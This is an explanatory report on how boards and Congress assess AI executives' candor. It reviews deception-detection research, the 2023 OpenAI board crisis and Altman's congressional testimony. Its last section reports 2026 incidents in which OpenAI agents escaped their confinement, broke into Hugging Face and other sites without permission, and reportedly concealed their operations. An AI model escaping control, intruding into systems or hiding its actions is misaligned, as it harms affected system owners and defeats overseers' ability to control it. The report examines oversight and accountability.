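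*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) compared 109 calls that came before a restatement with 218 calls by similar companies that had no restatement on record. A model that used only the words spoken on the calls rated the restating company as a higher risk than a comparison company about 63% of the time. A model that used only public facts, such as the company's size, losses and late filings, did so 65% of the time. Adding the words to the public facts brought no measurable gain, though there were too few cases to rule out a useful one.

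Much of the word model's predictive power came from companies with ties to special-purpose acquisition companies, listed shells that private firms merge with to reach the stock market. Many of these companies restated their accounts in 2021, around the time the regulator's staff issued a statement on one accounting question. Without these companies in the data, the model was no longer clearly better than guessing. It had partly learned to recognize a type of company, much as the airport staff had reacted to a type of passenger.

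Efe and colleagues also gave the transcripts to a large language model after masking the names of companies and people. The model ranked the restating company higher about 67% of the time, but it could also name the exact company behind 66% of the masked transcripts. It did nearly as well (65%) with only the company's name and the date of the call. The model came out in 2026, after the restatements, so its training data may have covered them. This would be a serious problem with AI leaders, who are among the most written-about executives in the world, because a language model used to judge their testimony would probably draw on their press coverage too.

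*Lie to me* (2026) describes a system that looks for evasive answers on earnings calls by combining a language model's ratings with an analysis of the speaker's voice. Its signal disappeared when the researchers swapped in audio from other calls, so it responds to how an executive delivers a particular answer. But executives can have honest reasons to be evasive, such as legal advice or a trade secret.

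### AI models as lie detectors

David Markowitz and colleagues at Michigan State University and the University of Oklahoma ran 12 experiments in which Google's AI model Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. The model played more than 19,000 judges with different personas. In one experiment it recognized 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. It therefore judged about 80% of the honest people to be lying.

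This bias lowered accuracy most when liars were rare. On interviews about cheating, with a realistic share of liars, the model was right 15.9% of the time, while people score over 70%. When people talked about their friends, the bias reversed, and the model judged 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. A board that bought such a tool wouldn't know in advance whether it would be biased toward judging statements about AI safety as lies or as truth.

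Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, so these results are weak evidence about today's best ones, but broader evidence also gives reason for doubt. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models that judged written or transcribed statements. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Large language models did no better than much simpler methods, and all the models tended to do worse on data from sources they had not trained on.

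The researchers blame poor data more than poor models. Only about one in eight of the research reports used statements whose truth could be fully verified, and 42% dealt with fake reviews. Some data sets came from real trials, where researchers inferred who had lied from the court's decision. That matters because *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy was nearly 80% for real trials but barely above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Better data might allow higher accuracy, but Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggests that liars' words and behavior contain little evidence of lying, which would limit even a more powerful model.

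### People who get help from an AI tool

Even an accurate tool would help only if people used it well. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten short written statements each, on subjects such as a car accident or a missed work deadline. Beside each statement, participants saw a verdict from an invented AI lie detector and its confidence level. Roughly half the participants got a tool that was right 54% of the time, the others got one that was right 89% of the time, and the researchers told them which they had.

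Participants moved away from the tool's accusations much more than from its verdicts of honesty, and furthest when the tool was most confident. Some of this may be an artifact of the scale, because someone who agrees with a very confident verdict but is less sure will still give a different rating. The drop in performance is more convincing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the good tool scored 0.90 alone, but people who used it scored only 0.76. People who used the poor tool scored 0.57, about the same as the tool alone (0.54).

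Participants who thought they were better at spotting lies than the tool tended to depart further from its verdicts. Directors who pride themselves on reading people might do the same. But the researchers cite a 2024 study by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to consult a lie-detection algorithm were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw its verdicts automatically. A board that brings in a lie detector because it already distrusts its chief executive may therefore believe an accusation too readily.

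### What a useful tool would require

Suppose a tool correctly judges 74% of lies and 74% of truths, and a director again starts with a 10% suspicion that a claim is false. A verdict of "lie" would raise the suspicion to about 24%, so about three out of four accusations would be wrong. If the tool were right 89% of the time, the suspicion would rise to about 47%. In either case, the verdict is at most a reason to check the claim.

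Using a lie-detection tool to choose which claims to check is only worthwhile if it points a board to claims it wouldn't have checked anyway. A claim that a dangerous new model is safe deserves a check whatever the tool's result. A congressional committee with few staff and hundreds of statements from several companies could gain more than a board from a ranking of which to check first. Even then, somebody would have to show that the tool works on executives' statements about technology, using cases where the truth later came out, and that it adds to what the committee could learn from public records.

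The tool would also have to keep working once executives knew about it. Investor relations consultants told Larcker and Zakolyukina that executives sometimes rehearse extensively for earnings calls, and the two researchers warn that heavy rehearsal would make lies very hard to detect from words. They also published their formula, so a speechwriter could score a draft with it and replace "fantastic" and "everybody knows" until the draft no longer scored as deceptive. A language model could do the same in seconds. Prepared testimony to Congress would be especially easy to adjust this way, because staff and lawyers can rewrite it before the executive reads it out.

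Keeping the method secret would make it harder to game, but also harder to test. When DHS asked outside experts to review the 2011 study of SPOT, they didn't get details of the signs or the study data because of TSA's security concerns, and several felt that this hampered their work. A board that bought a secret tool would have to rely on the vendor's claim that it worked.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss honest mistakes, which may be more common than lies. Efe and colleagues point out that most restatements correct errors rather than fraud, and that managers may not know during an earnings call that a correction is coming.

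## The OpenAI board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer believed what he told them. He was reinstated five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The dismissal is the best-documented case of a board acting on distrust of an AI company's leader, partly because several participants later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

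### The board's power to dismiss

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that directors had a duty to put the mission ahead of investors' profits. The independent directors held no shares, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

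The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, and the directors didn't have to prove misconduct to anyone.

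With the same legal powers but slightly different members, the board would probably not have had the four votes to remove Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but that it hadn't been feasible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The investor Reid Hoffman, who had potential conflicts of interest, was one of the directors who left in 2023.

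### What directors could see without going through Altman

The independent directors had other jobs and were rarely at the company. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley there about as often as the board met, and he thought neither she nor Toner attended every meeting in person. The independent directors depended on Altman, or on people who reported to him, for most of what they knew about unreleased models.

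Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she also said Altman often gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could hardly tell whether those processes worked.

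The directors could get information without going through Altman by requesting records or talking to senior staff, including Sutskever, who was both an employee and a director. But until March 2024, OpenAI had no anonymous hotline through which other staff could warn the board. An executive who complained had to trust that the directors wouldn't let Altman find out.

### The evidence against him

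The clearest evidence came from a request for records. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman had told the board that a safety panel had approved features of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the most contested features. She could check his claim without judging whether he seemed sincere. The records couldn't show whether he had lied or been misinformed, but either way the board now knew that it couldn't rely on his word about safety approvals.

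Toner's other examples came from the directors' own experience of Altman. She said that, besides the ChatGPT launch, he hadn't told them about his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said that in October 2023, after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

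Sutskever's memos contained the most material. At the request of the independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. The New Yorker reported a total of about 70 pages. On the first page of the Altman memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

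| What directors had | Kind of evidence | Where it came from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launched without notice | Track record | Directors' own knowledge | Staff may have thought the launch minor |
| Undisclosed ownership of the Startup Fund | Track record | Not from Altman | He reportedly had no financial interest in it |
| Claim that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features | Document | Records that Toner requested | A false statement may be a mistake |
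| Alleged lies to remove Toner | Track record | Other directors | Mostly one person's word against another's |
| Sutskever's memos | Document, mixed with hearsay | Mostly screenshots from one executive | Nobody asked the people named in them |

None of this evidence concerns Altman's demeanor, and his skill in conversation had, if anything, protected him. Toner said the directors took so long to act because Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single episode. They changed their minds when they looked at the episodes together.

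### How far the memos could be trusted

The screenshots count as independent evidence because Altman neither chose nor controlled them, but someone else did select them. Sutskever testified that most or all of them came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he "fully believed" what she told him.

OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with Sutskever, and several claims turned out to be at best secondhand. The memo stated that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he hadn't asked Brockman about an allegation that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman.

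The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, and that he had realized only in hindsight that he didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed it.

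The memo named people the directors might talk to. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up with them, and he didn't recall discussing it with other directors. When asked why he hadn't spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks secondhand knowledge is useful mainly as "an invitation for further investigation".

Part of the memo came from Sutskever's own experience rather than hearsay. He said that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run, though OpenAI's lawyer questioned whether this amounted to lying.

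When a case rests on a pattern of episodes, its strength depends heavily on whether the sources are independent. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a director thinks there is a 10% chance that a chief executive habitually misleads the board, and then learns of five episodes, each twice as likely if that is true as if it is false. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of about 78%. If all five depend on the judgment of one colleague who may be biased or mistaken, they might be worth little more than a single episode, which would raise the probability to only 18%.

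OpenAI's directors were between these cases. The ChatGPT launch and the safety-panel records didn't depend on Murati, but much of the memo did. A few interviews could have made the directors much more certain either way.

### Five days in November

The board announced its decision on Friday, 17 November. In a public statement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led the directors to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them, which made it harder for the board to do its job. The statement included no examples or documents. Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay as president, and he quit the same day.

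According to Gizmodo, Toner said the directors had told only their lawyers about the dismissal in advance because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Secrecy made sense if they were right about him, but it meant that staff, investors and reporters heard the accusation without supporting evidence. The Associated Press story that O'Brien (2023) co-wrote the next day could only repeat the board's wording and attribute it to a review.

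By Saturday there were reports that the directors, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back. Sutskever testified that on that day or the next, the board discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He didn't know which company had contacted the other first. He opposed the idea, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

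OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her point makes sense for a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity rather than to the company, but Sutskever, who had voted with her, thought it was "definitely" not consistent at that moment. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

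On Monday, 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors brought both men back and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. In the letter, the employees called the board incapable of overseeing OpenAI and complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their allegations.

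Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's employees gave it more influence than a vote would have. If the employees had left together, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff. The directors could still legally refuse to reinstate Altman, but that would no longer have kept him away from the technology, since he could have built it at Microsoft.

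Murati, Lightcap and Kwon were among those who signed the letter. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, and the memo attributed claims to the other two. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Their signatures don't show that the accusations were false, because someone can believe a leader lies and still prefer that leader to the company's collapse. At a trial in 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he wrote the memo and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But in November 2023 the directors needed witnesses who would stand by the accusations in public, and they had none outside the board.

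In an interview that December, Toner also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, Fortune (2023) reported.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back as president, and neither man got a board seat at first. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director.

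### The WilmerHale review

The new board commissioned an inquiry, which the old board had not done. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to Taylor's update to the announcement of Altman's return (OpenAI, 2023). The firm started on 8 December 2023 and finished by 8 March 2024. It conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

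OpenAI's summary of the review contains findings that favor each side. WilmerHale concluded that:

- The old board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons, and the board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman.
- The decision resulted from a breakdown of trust. Worries about safety, security, money, the speed of development or what OpenAI had told its investors, customers and partners did not cause it.
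- The board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- The directors had expected their decision to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The committee then recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both. Altman rejoined the board the same day (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*).

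OpenAI published only this summary, and no interview notes or documents. OODA Loop (2024) referred to a report that the lawyers had submitted, while OpenAI mentioned only briefings to the committee. Either way, outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions.

The summary doesn't say whether Altman had in fact misled the directors, which mattered most to anyone judging his honesty. Its finding that the board's statement accurately recounted the board's reasons means that the directors really did distrust him, not that they were right to. That his conduct "did not mandate removal" is also a weak finding, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't oblige it to. The same finding could be true of someone who had lied several times about small things.

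WilmerHale's finding on safety is also easy to overread. Toner complained, among other things, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The finding concerns the board's reasons for acting, and directors may distrust what they are told about safety without having decided that any product is dangerous.

### The case for bringing Altman back

Altman's supporters have good arguments, starting with procedure. The directors accused Altman of dishonesty without asking him about it, and they relied on a memo whose author hadn't spoken to the people it mentioned. The law firm examined far more evidence than the old board had and did not find that he had to be removed. Taylor cited the firm's conclusions when Toner repeated her accusations in 2024, and said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues".

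Several of the episodes also have innocent explanations. Staff reportedly regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use its underlying model since March 2022, so Altman may not have thought the launch worth reporting to the board. Fan and Nguyen cite a press report that his control of the Startup Fund was temporary and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it, though they still consider his dual role a serious conflict of interest. These explanations do more to weaken the charge of lying than to answer the complaint that directors couldn't oversee a company whose chief executive decided what was worth telling them.

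The directors also had interests of their own. D'Angelo was developing Poe, an AI chat platform that arguably competed with OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen question the independence of Toner and McCauley, citing their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose members often worry about AI risk. Sutskever thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director, and he had at one point supported removing her. The merger talks with Anthropic, a day or two after the dismissal, added to suspicions of a hidden motive, but no public evidence shows that the directors planned a merger before dismissing Altman.

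If Altman had not returned, most of OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had authority over them. So even a director who fully believed the memos could have concluded that the mission was safer with Altman back under a board than outside one.

Employees' support for Altman is weaker evidence of his honesty than the number of signatures suggests. They knew him as a boss, but hardly any of them could know what he had told the board in private. They also had a financial reason to save the company, because OpenAI's structure let them earn a share of profits, up to a cap.

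Altman conceded on a call with reporters in March 2024 that he should have handled his conflict with a former director with more grace and care. Taylor and Summers later wrote in The Economist that they didn't accept Toner's and McCauley's claims, and that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. Directors can easily get this kind of judgment wrong, because research on lie detection suggests that knowing someone makes people more trusting without making them much better at spotting lies. The four directors who dismissed Altman had dealt with him for years and had concluded that he wasn't forthcoming.

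### OpenAI's board since 2024

In March 2024 the board added three directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and created new committees and the whistleblower hotline. Two months later it set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. In September 2024 it removed him from the committee, appointed Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, and gave the committee the power to delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. The committee can therefore act on a doubt about one model without dismissing anyone, an intermediate step the 2023 board did not have ready.

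OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

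Critics think the nonprofit lost power in the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against it, points out that the nonprofit used to control the company's management. The campaign argues that the Foundation now controls only safety and security decisions and the choice of directors, and that it shares the power to fire them. The Foundation's board and the company's board also have nearly the same members. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

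In July 2026 the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY joined the boards as the company considered listing its shares, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. By November the Foundation had 11 directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano were also directors of the company, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which was written by critics. Altman and D'Angelo are the only members of the 2023 board who remain.

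Kolter and Christiano sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, so they owe no duty to the company's investors. However, they are the two directors whose main job is safety, and they can attend the company board's meetings only as observers, without a vote. If they lost confidence in Altman, they would presumably have to persuade the other Foundation directors, who include Altman and nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board.

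The new structure doesn't ensure that directors learn about problems either, and the safety committee can only act on those it hears about. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's decision to fire them had left former colleagues on safety work afraid to speak up. Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that people should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", so he isn't asking the public to take the committee's word.

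### Evidence and consequences

The old board based its decision mainly on the directors' own experience of Altman's track record, backed by screenshots that two executives had collected. Independent evidence was available, and Toner showed in the safety-panel episode how easy it could be to get. The directors could have asked for the underlying record every time Altman made a claim about safety, and they could have hired a law firm before the dismissal instead of leaving that to their successors. A full inquiry would have been hard to hide from Altman, since WilmerHale's later one took three months and involved interviews with dozens of people. Still, the directors could have questioned a few witnesses themselves, or suspended him while lawyers did so. Altman returned because staff threatened to leave. The new board looked into his candor afterwards, and the public has only its summary of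 what the lawyers found.

Nobody had set a penalty for misleading the board. If Altman's statement about the safety panel was false, OpenAI could have released features that the panel hadn't cleared, and Altman faced no known sanction when Toner found out. The directors' only serious penalty was dismissal, which was reversed after five days. In the earlier calculation, Toner's request had raised the chance of exposure, but the penalty for exposure stayed low because the board couldn't make a dismissal last.

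If the directors' claim was false, they would have removed an honest chief executive and nearly destroyed the company for nothing. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats before anyone had investigated whether they were right, so a future director who distrusts a chief executive has reason to expect the same. Nothing that has changed since 2023 would prevent staff from threatening to leave if a board dismissed a popular leader today. A board is more likely to withstand that threat if it can show the staff its evidence on the first day.

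## What Congress was told about OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Members of Congress know much less about OpenAI than its directors did in 2023, and they can't dismiss anyone there. They can ask Altman questions, but how they ask determines whether he has to answer and whether a false answer is a crime.

### How Congress gets answers

Most of what company leaders tell Congress is voluntary. A chief executive who declines a committee's invitation to testify or ignores a member's letter breaks no law. At a hearing, each member gets a few minutes to ask questions, and senators can send written follow-ups afterwards, known as questions for the record. The Senate Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses by custom, but not every committee does. Members also meet executives in private.

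A committee can also issue a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, but the majority party usually controls that power. Someone who defies a subpoena can face up to a year in jail for contempt of Congress, but only if the full House or Senate votes to hold that person in contempt and the Justice Department decides to prosecute.

Two federal laws punish false answers with up to five years in prison. The perjury law covers testimony under oath. The false-statements law also covers unsworn answers to a committee's inquiry, though probably not a reply to a letter that a member sends without a committee's authority. Under either law, prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and that it could have influenced the inquiry.

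A misleading answer may not be perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out a film producer's perjury conviction. A lawyer had asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The court held that a literally true answer isn't perjury even if the witness means to mislead, because the questioner can ask a follow-up.

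### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, and that several of them told CNBC his comments had impressed them.

At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which reforms they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy then asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman replied, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy asked, "Really?" and Altman said yes. When Kennedy joked that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman said, "I'm doing this because I love it." Kennedy's questions ended there, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

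Altman's answer mattered because he was recommending rules for his own industry and had just told the senators that he had no share of the profits, which would have been the most obvious motive to mislead them.

Altman did have an indirect share in OpenAI. Y Combinator, which he used to run, had invested in OpenAI through a fund in which he was a limited partner, an investor with no part in managing it. He confirmed this interest in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he hadn't told the Senate, Altman conceded that he hadn't mentioned it but said it was well understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds", according to trial coverage that AIChief carried. Molo asked whether he had taken Kennedy for "a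 very sophisticated investor". Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

Altman's answer to Kennedy was literally true, since the fund held the shares and he held a share of the fund. Someone with a pension wouldn't normally claim to own equity in every company the pension fund invests in. He also didn't hide the interest from reporters. On 22 June 2023, five weeks after the hearing, Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that Altman called his potential gain through Y Combinator "immaterial".

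Unlike most people with pensions, though, Altman used to run the firm behind the fund, and Kennedy's "Really?" gave him an easy opening to mention it. He also had a second indirect stake, through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* says this stake was not public until he mentioned it in an interview. He has since sold that stake. Even if Altman was not candid, a perjury case based on the Y Combinator interest would be very weak after *Bronston*.

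### What a senator could have checked that day

Altman's claim about his pay was easy to check because OpenAI's nonprofit has to publish tax returns that list what it pays its officers. *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (Jin and Clark, 2026) puts his 2024 salary at $66,000, which fits what he told Kennedy.

His claim about equity was much harder to check. As a private company, OpenAI didn't have to publish a list of its owners. Senators must disclose their investments every year, but a private witness who advises them on legislation doesn't have to. Even a full list of OpenAI's owners might have shown only the name of a Y Combinator fund.

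The best document may have been OpenAI's website. Rude Vulture, a weak source, relays sworn testimony that the site had mentioned the Y Combinator interest "for as long as I can remember". The testimony gives no date, so it doesn't settle whether a senator's staff could have found the statement on 16 May. There was also a clue in the hearing room, where the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had introduced Altman as a former president of Y Combinator, according to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*.

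Even without a document, Kennedy could have asked Altman whether he had any direct or indirect interest in OpenAI, including through funds. A truthful answer would have revealed the Y Combinator stake, and a false one would have been much easier to prosecute. The senators had a second chance in their written questions, but none of them asked about ownership.

Asking only about OpenAI shares would also have missed Altman's larger stakes in other companies that could benefit from OpenAI's decisions. A document that Molo showed the court listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, as of the end of 2025. They included a $1.7 billion stake in the fusion company Helion Energy, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman had invested $375 million in Helion in 2021, two years before the hearing, and later proposed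 that OpenAI invest about $500 million in the company.

These figures on Helion come from a letter that the House Oversight Committee (2026) sent Altman on 8 May 2026, citing press reports. The committee's chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing on how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest, along with its policies on them and all documents since 2015 about the board committee that reviews them. He set a deadline of 22 May. Congress would learn far more from these records than from questioning Altman again, but the letter was not a subpoena.

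### What the written answers added

In his opening statement at the hearing, Altman also said that OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing any new system. In June, he gave a narrower account in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). He wrote that completely new models would undergo extensive testing, while small changes to existing models went through only some of the tests. He also wrote that an internal safety board reviewed some models, generally those likely to be much more capable than earlier ones.

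Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman enclosed a report on GPT-4's risks and explained that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets and sometimes used "more holistic and qualitative criteria". So OpenAI had no fixed list of tests to pass, although Altman had recommended at the hearing that the law require one.

Altman therefore disclosed more in his written answers than at the hearing, probably because he and his staff had weeks to respond to a specific request. But the answers were still the company's description of itself. In their written questions, no senator asked for the safety board's records, the kind of document from which Toner learned that a panel had not approved everything Altman said it had.

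A transcript is useful even to people who can't check the testimony at the time, because it records exactly what the speaker said. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic lawmakers from Massachusetts, later quoted Altman's written testimony on safety testing back to him in a letter about warnings from OpenAI insiders. Anyone can also compare his testimony on licensing with his later position. In 2023 he agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should license powerful AI tools and be able to take the license away. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject a requirement for approval before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. The change shows that senators shouldn't treat a witness's support for a law as a commitment, but it doesn't show that he lied in 2023, since people can honestly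 change their minds about policy.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run by OpenAI got out of the environment meant to confine them. They then entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. The press later reported more incidents.

The most complete list is in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three support whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI, but they link to reports by Reuters and The New York Times for the later incidents. The dates in the second column, other than July, are those of the news reports.

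| Incident | How it became public | OpenAI's disclosure | What members of Congress learned from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face announced the breach in July | In July, after Hugging Face's announcement | Altman discussed it with lawmakers in late July, and a spokesperson cited OpenAI's published report in September |
| Agents hijacked a German-language wiki | Outside investigators found it, and Reuters reported it on 4 September | After weeks of silence, according to Koch | Representative Pat Ryan accused OpenAI of "refusing to tell" members about other incidents |
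| Incident involving an Australian Medicare website | The New York Times reported it on 23 September | Late, as Altman conceded | Altman declined to testify on 30 September, according to the hearing's chairman |
| Incident involving US government agencies' websites | The New York Times reported it on 25 September | Late, as Altman conceded | As above |

The table is missing the date that would matter most for judging OpenAI's candor, the day the company first knew of each incident. OpenAI could have stayed silent because it was hiding something, because it was still investigating, or because it hadn't noticed. Members of Congress didn't have the internal logs and messages that would show which.

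OpenAI has explained the delays only briefly in public. Altman said, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Nate Evans, a spokesperson, told reporters that OpenAI had investigated the Hugging Face incident extensively and published a detailed report on what happened and what it was changing, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). There can be good reasons to wait, since an early account may be wrong and a company may want to close a security gap before describing it. These are weaker reasons to withhold information from the owners of the affected systems, who need to know quickly, or from a member of Congress who asks in confidence.

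OpenAI may not be slower than its competitors to disclose incidents. Anthropic and Meta also run agents, and a fair comparison would need to include when each company discovered each incident and when it first told anyone. A company that discloses nothing can look safer than one that discloses late. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some critical incidents to the state within 15 days, but the reports are confidential, and much of the law's definition of a critical incident is limited to cases of death, injury or catastrophic risk.

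### Senators ask, and Altman declines

Altman met lawmakers in late July and discussed the breach, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). Private meetings leave no public transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked him about other incidents or what he said. House Democrats sent their 23 questions in August.

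Senators became more forceful after further press reports. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from Altman, citing reporting in The New York Times. His office's announcement, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), refers in its title to agents that had concealed their operations. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation the next day. The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for documents and policies by 1 October.

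Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models. This request would do the most to reduce Congress's reliance on Altman's word, because the agencies could judge the risks for themselves.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before the deadline for OpenAI's documents. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators questioned other witnesses, including a law professor who discussed whether existing law would make developers pay for damage by their agents. Even if Altman had come, the senators might have learned little from him without OpenAI's documents.

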